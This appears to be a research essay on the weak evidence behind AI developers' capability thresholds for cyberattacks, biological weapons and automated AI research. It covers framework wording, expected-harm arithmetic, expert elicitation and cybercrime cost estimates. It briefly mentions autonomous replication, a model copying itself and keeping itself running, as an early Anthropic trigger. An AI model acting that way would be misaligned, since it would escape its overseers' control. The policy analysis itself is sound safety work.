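# Missing evidence behind AI safety thresholds in cyber, biology and AI research automation

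## What capability thresholds are and what evidence they need

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator has said in advance that stronger safeguards will be required. The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish these thresholds in safety frameworks, most often for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the practice in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first framework in September of that year. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had a framework by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

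Companies can use these thresholds to decide whether to release a model, who gets to use it and whether to continue training. Where to set them is an empirical question, and much of the data needed to answer it does not exist.

### How a threshold works

A working threshold has four parts: a stated ability, a test for it, a verdict on the test, and a safeguard that follows from the verdict. OpenAI applied all four to one model in the summer of 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model at High needs strong safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. In cyber, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

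OpenAI tested a model called Astra for that ability using internal evaluations and expert assessments. On 7 August, it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it tightened its controls on that basis. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that Astra meets the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

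By then most of the safeguards were under way. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists the strictest security controls for any computing job involving Astra and monitoring of every use of the model with tools. Many jobs stayed paused until they met the new standard, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. A developer that sets a threshold too low therefore loses money and time, but setting it too high leaves a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

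OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and interpreted the results. Its internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, its leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a comparison of the main frameworks, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) object that companies often rely on proprietary tests, so outsiders can hardly check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

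A test score also does not automatically determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance, saying that predefined tests may miss emerging risks or raise the alarm too early. It asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

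### Why ability stands in for harm

The ultimate purpose of a safety framework is to prevent harm. A risk threshold is a limit on harm itself, expressed as a likelihood and a severity. A hypothetical example is "no more than one chance in a thousand per year of an attack that kills fifty people".

No developer can test a model against a statement like that, because the chance of such an attack depends on how many people want to attempt it, how skilled they are and what defences they meet, and a company can observe little of this. But it can run the model against a simulated computer network before release and record how far the model gets.

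Past harm also offers little guidance. OpenAI tracks an area closely only if the harm would be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with existing tools (its example is the tools of 2021) and without advanced AI. A company that selects risks this way should expect almost no past incidents to learn from, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may need safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

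Developers therefore work backwards from the harm to an ability. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to its framework, as quoted by METR, the company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Anterola and colleagues, following earlier work by Koessler and colleagues, recommend a more formal version in which the developer models the risk first and uses the result to set the capability threshold. In both approaches the threshold is a proxy for harm, so its usefulness depends on how strongly the ability is linked to the harm.

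### What governments ask for

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more have joined since. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Read literally, this wording describes risk thresholds, but most of the thresholds the companies published were capability thresholds.

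*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the AI Act, is more specific about the form thresholds must take. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, and at least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. A signatory whose model has reached its top tier therefore has to define another. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which has no cyber level above Critical, that would mean adding a level once a model reached Critical.

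As Anterola and colleagues summarise them, SB 53 and the RAISE Act both treat a risk as catastrophic if it involves materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage. In SB 53 this must be property damage from a single incident, so a billion dollars lost across thousands of unrelated small frauds would not count.

This benchmark sets how much harm matters, but SB 53 leaves developers to judge what a model must be able to do before harm on that scale becomes likely. Developers also have their own definitions, which set a higher bar for harm. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore fall well short of OpenAI's threshold despite far exceeding the statutory one. Anthropic's *Responsible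 Scaling Policy* (2026) declines to adopt any statutory definition and uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. Anthropic addresses the statutes in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) did much the same in May, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

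### The wording of three frameworks

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and amended it four times by July; version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would "evolve" the framework. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use) and a safety review before each stage of deployment, but version 2 still appears to supply the thresholds. The wording for Google DeepMind comes from version 3.0, dated September 2025, which Anterola and colleagues also used in their July 2026 comparison.

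| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | No threshold. | High: the model removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. Critical: without human intervention, it finds unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits, or it plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. | The model provides enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale". |
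| Biology and chemistry | Known weapons: the model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: it substitutes for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. | High: the model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats. Critical: it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a threat without human intervention. | The model provides uplift to actors with low to medium resources, resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale. |
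| AI research | The model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research. | High: the model's effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of model improvement in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. | A separate set of levels for machine-learning research. Anterola and colleagues judge that a threshold on the rate of AI progress covers its language along with that of the other two companies. |

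The most obvious difference is in cyber, where Anthropic's cell is empty. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic described a worrying cyber ability, the automation of sophisticated destructive attacks, but left the exact threshold open as "not clear at present". It dropped the category in version 3.0. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber ability, as Anterola and colleagues note, but no commitment in the policy depends on the results. At OpenAI, a model has already reached the highest level for cyber.

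Even when two companies have a threshold for the same danger, the thresholds may describe different kinds of thing. OpenAI's cyber levels are based on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold is based on additional expected harm, so a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. For example, a model that can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended company qualifies as High, but whether it adds much harm depends on whether attackers were short of skilled labour and how fast defenders respond. A threshold based on ability is easier to test, but meeting it doesn't show how much harm would follow. A threshold based on harm addresses that directly, but no test of a model can measure the harm itself. Anthropic's biological thresholds fall somewhere between, since they are based on a model's ability to help people with weapons but also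 consider the damage those weapons could do.

The frameworks also use different baselines for uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI's High threshold in biology compares the model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. A new model might add much more to a 2021 search engine than to a 2023 chatbot, so the same experimental result could count as large uplift under one framework and modest uplift under another.

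Few of the thresholds contain a number. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft describes its thresholds as qualitative and argues that this makes them more flexible while the science is immature. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, rely heavily on benchmark scores. In the three frameworks above, neither the cyber nor the biological thresholds specify a success rate, a number of attacks or a quantity of harm. The AI research thresholds do include figures. Anthropic counts costs as competitive if they are within a factor of five, and it defines a doubled pace as one year bringing as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. If a normal year tripled both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, the overall gain would be ninefold, and a doubled year would bring a gain of about 81-fold. OpenAI's figure of one fifth of the time implies a fivefold pace.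 Progress at three times the baseline rate could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

Even a numerical threshold can be unclear about what it measures. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of progress in overall AI capabilities, since readers could take the earlier text to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level. Anthropic admits in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

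### What calibration would mean

Calibrating a threshold means setting it using evidence that links a measured ability to a level of harm. Engineers routinely do the equivalent. A manufacturer of lifting rope, for example, pulls samples until they snap, records the load each time, and rates the rope at a fraction of the breaking load. Someone has to choose the safety margin, but the rating still rests on failure data that others can check by repeating the tests.

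AI thresholds have no comparable evidence behind them. That would require a record of many models of known ability, each released to a known population, with a count of the severe harms that followed. Nobody should want that record to exist for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues describe the companies' current thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. They also describe the parameter values in their own cyber calculation, including success probabilities and attack volumes, as illustrative priors.

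One of Anthropic's early thresholds was autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, which it treated as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic says it wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats. In October 2024 it demoted the trigger to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, having concluded that the ability, at the level it had originally considered, did not call for those safeguards. Setting a provisional threshold seems reasonable when the threats are poorly understood, but such a threshold can be too low or too high.

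In the absence of failure data, a developer has to assemble the link between ability and harm from separate measurements. For cyber and biology these feed an estimate of expected harm, which is the number of attempts a year times the chance of success times the harm per success. Automated AI research has no single victim or method of attack, so its threshold has to rest on the speed of AI progress instead. Together the three areas call for six quantities:

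1. Baseline harm, the damage that people cause, or would cause, without AI. Any claim about "additional" harm starts from this figure.
2. Tested capability, or what the model can do under controlled conditions, together with some account of which parts of a real attack the tests leave out.
3. Uplift to real people. A model may answer expert questions well and still add little for a novice who cannot carry out the advice.
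4. Exposure, meaning how many people with harmful aims can get at the ability. This depends on how well the safeguards hold and on the release condition: whether the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, offers public access, admits only vetted users or keeps the model in-house.
5. The pace of AI progress, which requires a common scale for models of different generations and a trend from the years before AI contributed much to the research.
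6. Attribution, the share of any acceleration that comes from automated research. Larger staffs and more computing power also speed up progress, and a rising curve looks the same whichever of them is behind it.

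## Expected harm: the quantities behind a calibrated threshold

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try a certain fraud, one in twenty succeeds and each success costs the victim $40,000. The expected harm is then 1,000 × 0.05 × $40,000, or $2 million a year. To find how much harm an AI system adds, an analyst calculates this product for a world with the system and for a world without it, and subtracts:

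added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

Here N is the number of attempts, P the chance of success and h the harm per success. The subscript 1 stands for the world with AI and 0 for the baseline. If there are several kinds of attack, the analyst adds up the differences across them.

An AI system can raise any of the three terms, and the increases multiply. If it doubles the number of fraud attempts and raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, expected harm rises from $2 million to $4.8 million. The extra attempts alone would add $2 million, and the higher success rate alone would add $400,000. The remaining $400,000 arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often.

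Someone setting a threshold would want this calculation because it expresses ability and harm in the same unit. Other industries already set limits this way. American aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). A regulator could in principle set this kind of limit for AI, but someone would first have to estimate the three terms.

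### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

Murray and colleagues propose six steps for doing so. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), tests the method on cybercrime. One of its scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company, shows how the steps fit together.

The analyst first chooses which scenarios to model. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and Murray and colleagues' categories allow 560 combinations. For their cyber study, they kept the nine that were common, plausible and likely to change with AI. In the ransomware scenario, a criminal group breaks into a small company, copies its data, encrypts the originals, and demands money to decrypt them and to keep the copy private.

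In the second step, the analyst breaks the scenario into quantities to estimate: how many such groups exist, how many attacks each attempts in a year, how likely each stage is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. In the third step, the analyst uses incident reports and past cases to estimate these quantities for attackers who don't use AI.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, the measurable quantities from which the analyst infers AI's effect. In practice these are mostly benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues require that the benchmark still separates good models from better ones, that researchers accept it as a sound measure, and that its tasks resemble the stage in question. In the fifth step, experts estimate how each part of the scenario would change as the score rises. In the sixth step, a computer simulation combines their estimates. It draws a value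 for each part from the experts' range, puts the values into the formula, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

The result would be a claim such as "if a model scores above this level, annual damage will probably exceed $1 billion". This could calibrate a threshold, but the evidence is much weaker for some steps than for others. There are patchy records for the third step, but almost none for the fifth, which relies on judgement.

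The first step also favours familiar attacks, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge, because it selects scenarios partly by how common they have been. They think this is defensible for estimates about a year ahead. It is less suitable for frameworks like OpenAI's, which concentrate on harms that nobody could previously have caused.

### Stages that must all succeed, and alternative routes

Analysts usually have to calculate an attack's chance of success from smaller probabilities. When an attack has several stages and fails if any of them fails, they multiply the stages' chances of success. Anterola and colleagues give a phishing attack a 40% chance of getting into the victim's account and, once in, a 25% chance of turning that access into money. The whole attack therefore has a 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% chance of success. If AI help raised the first figure to 60%, that chance would rise to 15%.

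The multiplication rule limits how much help at the easy stages can achieve. An attack with three stages that succeed 50%, 50% and 1% of the time has a 0.25% chance of being completed. An AI system that made the first two stages certain would raise this to 1%, and only help at the last stage could raise it further. A test that covers only the first two stages could therefore show a large improvement while the attack remained unlikely to succeed. In biology, much of the disagreement is about whether the laboratory stages are this kind of bottleneck.

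A different rule applies when any one of several routes is enough. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of entering a network by deceiving an employee and a 20% chance by exploiting a software flaw, and can try both. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 44%. Adding the two chances would give 50%, which double-counts the cases in which both routes work. An attacker who can try only one route, perhaps because a failed attempt would expose the plan, has only that route's chance of success.

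Using the wrong rule to combine probabilities can distort the result as badly as using the wrong numbers. If a stage has three independent routes with a 10% chance each, an attacker who can try all of them succeeds about 27% of the time. An analyst who models the stage as a single route would estimate 10%. Anterola and colleagues warn that biological risk models can understate the danger in this way, because some stages that look like single obstacles may have alternative routes.

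### One row of a cyber calculation

Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cybercrime. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divide this among ten kinds of attack. For phishing, their figures are 80 million attempts a year, a 10% success rate and a cost of $10,000 per success. The baseline harm is therefore 80,000,000 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion a year.

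Anterola and colleagues chose the values of those three inputs, rather than measuring them, so that the ten rows would add up to $500 billion. Raising one row therefore requires lowering another. They acknowledge that the division among the rows is a modelling choice.

For a highly capable model under public access, they assume 20% more phishing attempts, with a success rate of 12%. The 16 million extra attempts add 16,000,000 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion of harm. The calculation applies the 12% rate only to the extra attempts and keeps the original 80 million at 10%, as if nobody already sending phishing emails had started using the model.

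This seems an odd assumption for a model that anyone can use. Existing criminals have at least as much reason to adopt it as newcomers do. If they all did, there would be 96 million attempts with a 12% success rate, causing $115.2 billion of harm. Subtracting the baseline leaves an increase of $35.2 billion, which is nearly double the figure in the table even though the only difference is who uses the tool.

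The choice affects the total even more. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI raises the success rate in six of their ten rows. If existing attackers in those six rows also succeeded at the higher rate, the added harm across all ten would be about $164 billion instead of the $67.9 billion they report. The other four rows, which cover the most sophisticated attacks, have to keep the original method because their assumed success rate is 1% or less for AI-assisted newcomers and 10% to 20% for professionals. Applying the newcomers' rate to everyone would imply that AI makes professionals less successful.

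### Testing the $67.9 billion total

The $67.9 billion figure is annual and assumes public access to a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues present it as an illustration, but it is worth testing because it is a worked attempt to connect a model's ability to an amount of harm. A figure used to guide a threshold should change substantially when the model's ability changes.

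Only two of the ten rows use a test result, so the other eight don't change with the model's score. Those two cover ransomware and data theft against large companies, and they take their success rate from a simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Many earlier models never completed it.

| Simulated attacks completed | Added harm from the two tested rows | Added harm from the other eight rows | Total per year |
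|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | $18.0 billion | $49.9 billion | $67.9 billion |
| 2 of 10 | $6.0 billion | $49.9 billion | $55.9 billion |
| 0 of 10 | none | $49.9 billion | $49.9 billion |

A model that has never completed the simulated attack is therefore assigned almost three quarters as much harm as one that usually completes it. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed the attack in none of its ten attempts, so it would be assigned the same $49.9 billion unless someone lowered the phishing and fraud figures by hand.

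All three models in the table would exceed a limit of $1 billion a year, the benchmark that Anterola and colleagues borrow from the American statutes. To separate the first model from the last, a regulator would need a limit between $50 billion and $68 billion. But the models' totals scale with the estimated cost of all cybercrime, which could plausibly be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. At the low end, the two totals would be about $10 billion and $13.6 billion, so neither model would exceed a $60 billion limit. At the high end, they would be about $100 billion and $136 billion, so both would exceed it. The more capable model has the higher total in each case, but no fixed dollar limit reliably separates the two.

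Anterola and colleagues propose triggering stronger safeguards when a model can complete the simulated attack at all, and they argue that this rule would stand even if the harm estimates changed. That is a reasonable way to set a threshold when the harm estimate is so uncertain, but it means that the threshold depends only on the test and isn't calibrated to the dollar figure.

The obvious repair would be to tie the phishing and fraud rows, which contribute most of the money in the calculation, to a test of their own, but a good test is missing. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the deception of people that phishing depends on. They used benchmarks of hacking ability instead and asked their estimators to extrapolate.

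The two tested rows also have a problem, because two estimates of the chance of completing this kind of attack differ by a factor of about seven. The simulated attack gives 60%, but Anterola and colleagues also multiply the probabilities of the attack's stages and get 8.4%. They don't resolve the discrepancy. It may arise partly because the stage probabilities come from the scenario of ransomware against small companies, while the simulation involves taking over a corporate network, where different stages are hard. Yet varying the two most important stages moves the product only between about 5% and 12%. If the 8.4% were right, the two rows would contribute about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion, and the total would fall to roughly $52 billion.

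The total may be too high because it leaves out defenders, who can use a capable model to find flaws and detect attacks. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if better defence offset half the added harm from the four mass-market rows, such as phishing, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If defence offset all of that harm, $18.25 billion would remain. The total may also be too low because they assume that the number of attacks grows by at most a fifth. It could grow far more if an AI system ran attacks by itself, since the number of human criminals would no longer limit it.

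They conclude that the harm from public access to such a model exceeds the $1 billion benchmark under any of these assumptions, and their arithmetic is correct. But most of their total consists of small crimes, which they acknowledge fall far short of the single incident that SB 53 requires.

Many small losses can have the same expected harm as a small chance of one catastrophe. A million frauds of $1,000 each cost $1 billion, and a 1% chance of a $100 billion attack also has an expected harm of $1 billion. Only the attack could be the kind of event that safety frameworks exist to prevent. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such rare extremes separately, because experts who estimate an average will probably give them too little weight.

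### Asking experts for the missing numbers

Where records are lacking, the numbers have to come from experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking for them, and the nuclear industry has long used it for accidents too rare to estimate from past cases. Murray and colleagues follow a version called the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first make their estimates alone and write down their reasons. They then discuss their differences as a group and revise their estimates individually, and the organisers combine the revised figures. For each quantity, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies in that range.

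The questions link a benchmark to a stage of an attack. An expert might have to assume that a certain coding task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would develop working malware. Repeating the question for increasingly hard tasks gives a curve from benchmark score to chance of success.

Collecting expert estimates is slow. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a small company. That scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, because it had ten quantities, each at five levels of difficulty.

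The experts agreed more closely about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, and they disagreed more about the quantities as the hypothetical model became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may partly be an artefact, since a probability cannot exceed 100% while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Some answers were strange. For example, one expert put a quantity at a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

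The experts also differed in how well they seemed to know their own limits. Someone whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The measure compares the experts only with one another, so a group that agreed closely but was wrong would still score well.

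For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues simulated experts by giving a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, five professional personas and asking each for estimates. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare simulated and human experts, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because the formula multiplies its terms, three quantities that were each 70% too low would make the product 97% too low. In the actual comparison, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total harm than the simulated experts did, by more than a factor of ten in places.

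The simulated experts also produced results that look wrong. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by a highly capable state, the AI systems of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected harm. The simulated experts argued that current tools might mislead attackers and slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also traced the results to how the estimates were expressed. The baseline included a small chance of very large values, which raised its average, while the simulated experts often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges that left out those values.

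For example, suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, so its average cost is $5.9 million. An estimator who thinks AI will double the usual cost, but forgets the rare $50 million case, will report an average of $2 million. That is about two thirds lower than the average without AI, even though the estimator believes AI makes the attack worse.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The figures also date quickly. One of their two benchmarks was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. In late 2025 they assumed the best models solved about 55% of it and treated a perfect score as a future scenario. By July 2026 the best score was around 93%, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark as saturated. A panel can spend up to a month of part-time work on one scenario, so a curve from score to harm may be nearly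 out of date by the time it is finished.

### Bayesian networks

Multiplying stage probabilities also gives the wrong answer when the same hidden factor affects several stages. In a two-stage attack, for example, half of the attackers might be skilled and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and pass each stage 10% of the time. The average success rate at each stage is 50%, so multiplying gives 25%. But skilled attackers complete the attack 81% of the time and unskilled ones 1% of the time, so the overall success rate is 41%.

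The multiplication rule still works if the second probability applies only to attackers who have passed the first stage. Most of these attackers are skilled, and as a group they have an 82% chance of passing the second stage, so the product is 0.50 × 0.82 = 41%. Murray and colleagues ask experts for this conditional probability, which is hard to estimate by intuition because the expert has to work out which attackers would remain after the first stage.

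A Bayesian network is a diagram that makes the hidden factor explicit. Each point stands for an uncertain fact, such as the attacker's skill or success at a stage, and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. Given the probabilities for each arrow, a computer can calculate the chance that the whole attack succeeds. It can also work backwards from a result to its likely cause. If investigators learn that an attacker has passed the first stage, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 50% to 90%.

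In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) recommend such networks as a basis for thresholds. They object that many company thresholds rely on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly connected to evidence about real threats. A network could combine test results with reports of how criminals behave, show how uncertain each part is and change as new information arrives. They work through AI-assisted phishing as a case study and deliberately propose no single threshold.

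This would address a weakness in the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, who treat ten kinds of attack as separate and add them up. Criminals often use stolen passwords to launch ransomware, so the phishing row and the ransomware rows may describe parts of the same crime. Anterola and colleagues suggest that a mature version of the calculation should model these connections.

But a Bayesian network needs more numbers than simple multiplication. A stage that depends on three yes-or-no facts needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and a fourth fact would make it sixteen. Those numbers would have to come from the same small pool of experts. Murray and colleagues already use a Bayesian network, and they simplified it for this reason. For example, it doesn't connect the number of attackers with their chance of success, though they would expect easier attacks to attract more people.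 It also assumes that attackers can succeed only by the routes in the diagram. A network makes assumptions like these easier to see and dispute, but it doesn't provide the missing data.

### Why nobody can yet validate the estimates

An expected-harm model should be easier to refute than a vague warning. Murray and colleagues observe that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays level, something in the model is wrong. They offer one prediction that others could check. Once AI systems can reliably do all the tasks in BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws, they expect each ransomware group of the kind they modelled to carry out substantially more attacks, enough for security companies to notice. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues still rated the benchmark as far from saturated, so the prediction could not yet be tested.

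Even then, a rise in attacks might have several causes, because criminals, defenders and the police are all changing their behaviour while AI systems improve. The records are also incomplete. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers rarely publicise their failures and that victims can report only the attacks they detect. We can't calculate a success rate from a count of successful attacks without also knowing how many attempts failed.

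The checks so far don't show that experts can judge what a more capable AI system would change. In one, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring about the baseline, although only one expert reviewed it. Agreement between human and simulated experts doesn't show that their estimates are right, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

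The most direct test would be an experiment that measures how often people succeed at a stage with and without AI help. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such experiments begin and compare them with the results. That could validate some of the stage probabilities for cyber, but not for the most serious scenarios, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers attacking an espionage target. The experiments could also cover only models that already exist. In biology, there are no sophisticated modern attacks to compare a forecast with, so even with an accurate measurement of one stage, researchers would have to use judgement to estimate the number of attempts and the harm per success.

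## Baseline harm: how much damage occurs without AI

Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can estimate its annual cost. Mass-casualty biological attacks are too rare for this, so their baseline has to come from statistical limits and forecasts.

Published estimates of cybercrime damage range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. In *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti compared 27 estimates, most of which they derived themselves from other people's data, and settled on about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this $500 billion total among ten kinds of attack.

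### How the $500 billion adds up

Attacks on businesses and public bodies account for about $200 billion of the total. This estimate comes from a British government survey of 2,180 businesses in 2025, of which 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the previous year. Of those, 16% had suffered some harm, such as stolen money or lost access to files, and the worst incident at each harmed business cost £8,260 on average. The average across all businesses, including those that suffered no harm, is about $726.

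Lukosiute and colleagues multiply this by 3 to cover incidents other than the worst one, by 1.4 million British businesses, by 1.8 to include the public sector, and by 32 to scale from the British economy to the world's. The result is about $176 billion, which they round up.

The multiplier of 3 is a subjective judgement, as they make clear. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the same calculation would give about $60 billion. But businesses that were attacked averaged about 20 attacks a year, and if each cost as much as the worst, the result would be about $1.2 trillion. Also, fewer than 80 of the businesses that supplied cost figures had 250 or more employees, so one very large company could shift the average considerably.

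Individuals lose another $200 billion. In 2020, Breen and colleagues asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of crime, including card fraud, extortion and sellers who never deliver. The answers imply an average loss of $49 per adult per year. Bank and card fraud accounts for $38 of that, but only about 1.1% of respondents had lost money that way, so more than three quarters of the estimate is based on the losses of roughly 110 people.

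To cover crimes outside the survey, Lukosiute and colleagues divide losses from the six surveyed kinds by those kinds' share of cybercrime against individuals. They use a share of 30%, which puts individual losses at about $207 billion after they adjust for inflation and scale up to the world economy. But their list of inputs gives 14% for 2024, because cryptocurrency and investment fraud have grown. With 14%, individual losses would be about $444 billion and the overall total about $740 billion.

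*Tracking the unseen* (2026), from the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, cites a Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimate that scammers stole more than $442 billion worldwide in 2024–25, which is close to the higher version. The match may be luck, but it suggests that $200 billion is more likely too low than too high.

The last $100 billion is spending on prevention. Market research firms put worldwide cybersecurity spending in 2024 at between $155 billion and $244 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues take $200 billion as a rough midpoint and assume that half pays for prevention and half for clean-up, which they have already counted. They couldn't check the firms' methods because the full reports are too expensive to buy.

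The total leaves out stolen intellectual property, damaged reputations, psychological harm and threats to national security. It also includes defence spending, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, but they still treat the whole $500 billion as the number of attempted attacks times the success rate times the harm per successful attack. About a fifth of the damage they assign to successful attacks is therefore money that people spent to stop attacks.

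Much larger totals usually measure something else. Cybercrime Magazine's *Cybercrime Statistics Worldwide* (2026) repeats a prediction of $10.5 trillion for 2025, which includes lost productivity, intellectual property and reputational harm. The magazine's publisher says it compounded this figure from earlier ones, and the rise from $6 trillion in 2021 works out to 15% a year. In 2018, the research organisation RAND published models that put the total between $799 billion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that these models estimate what attackers could destroy in theory, and that one of them counts every asset as exposed, including cornfields.

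Still, the upper half of their interval is plausible. A researcher at NIST, the American standards agency, extrapolated from a 2005 survey with 8,079 responses and estimated that the United States lost $168 billion to $770 billion in 2016. If we multiply by 3.8, the ratio of the world economy to the American one, even the low end becomes about $640 billion worldwide.

This baseline also includes some crime committed with AI. The survey of individuals dates from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, but the business survey dates from 2025, when criminals were already using them. The $500 billion is best read as the cost of cybercrime in recent years, which is probably close to, but not the same as, what it would have been without AI.

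### Why reported losses are so much lower

Victims of online crime reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI for 2024. The total for 2025 was $20.9 billion, 85% of it from fraud, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The global estimate is about 24 times as large.

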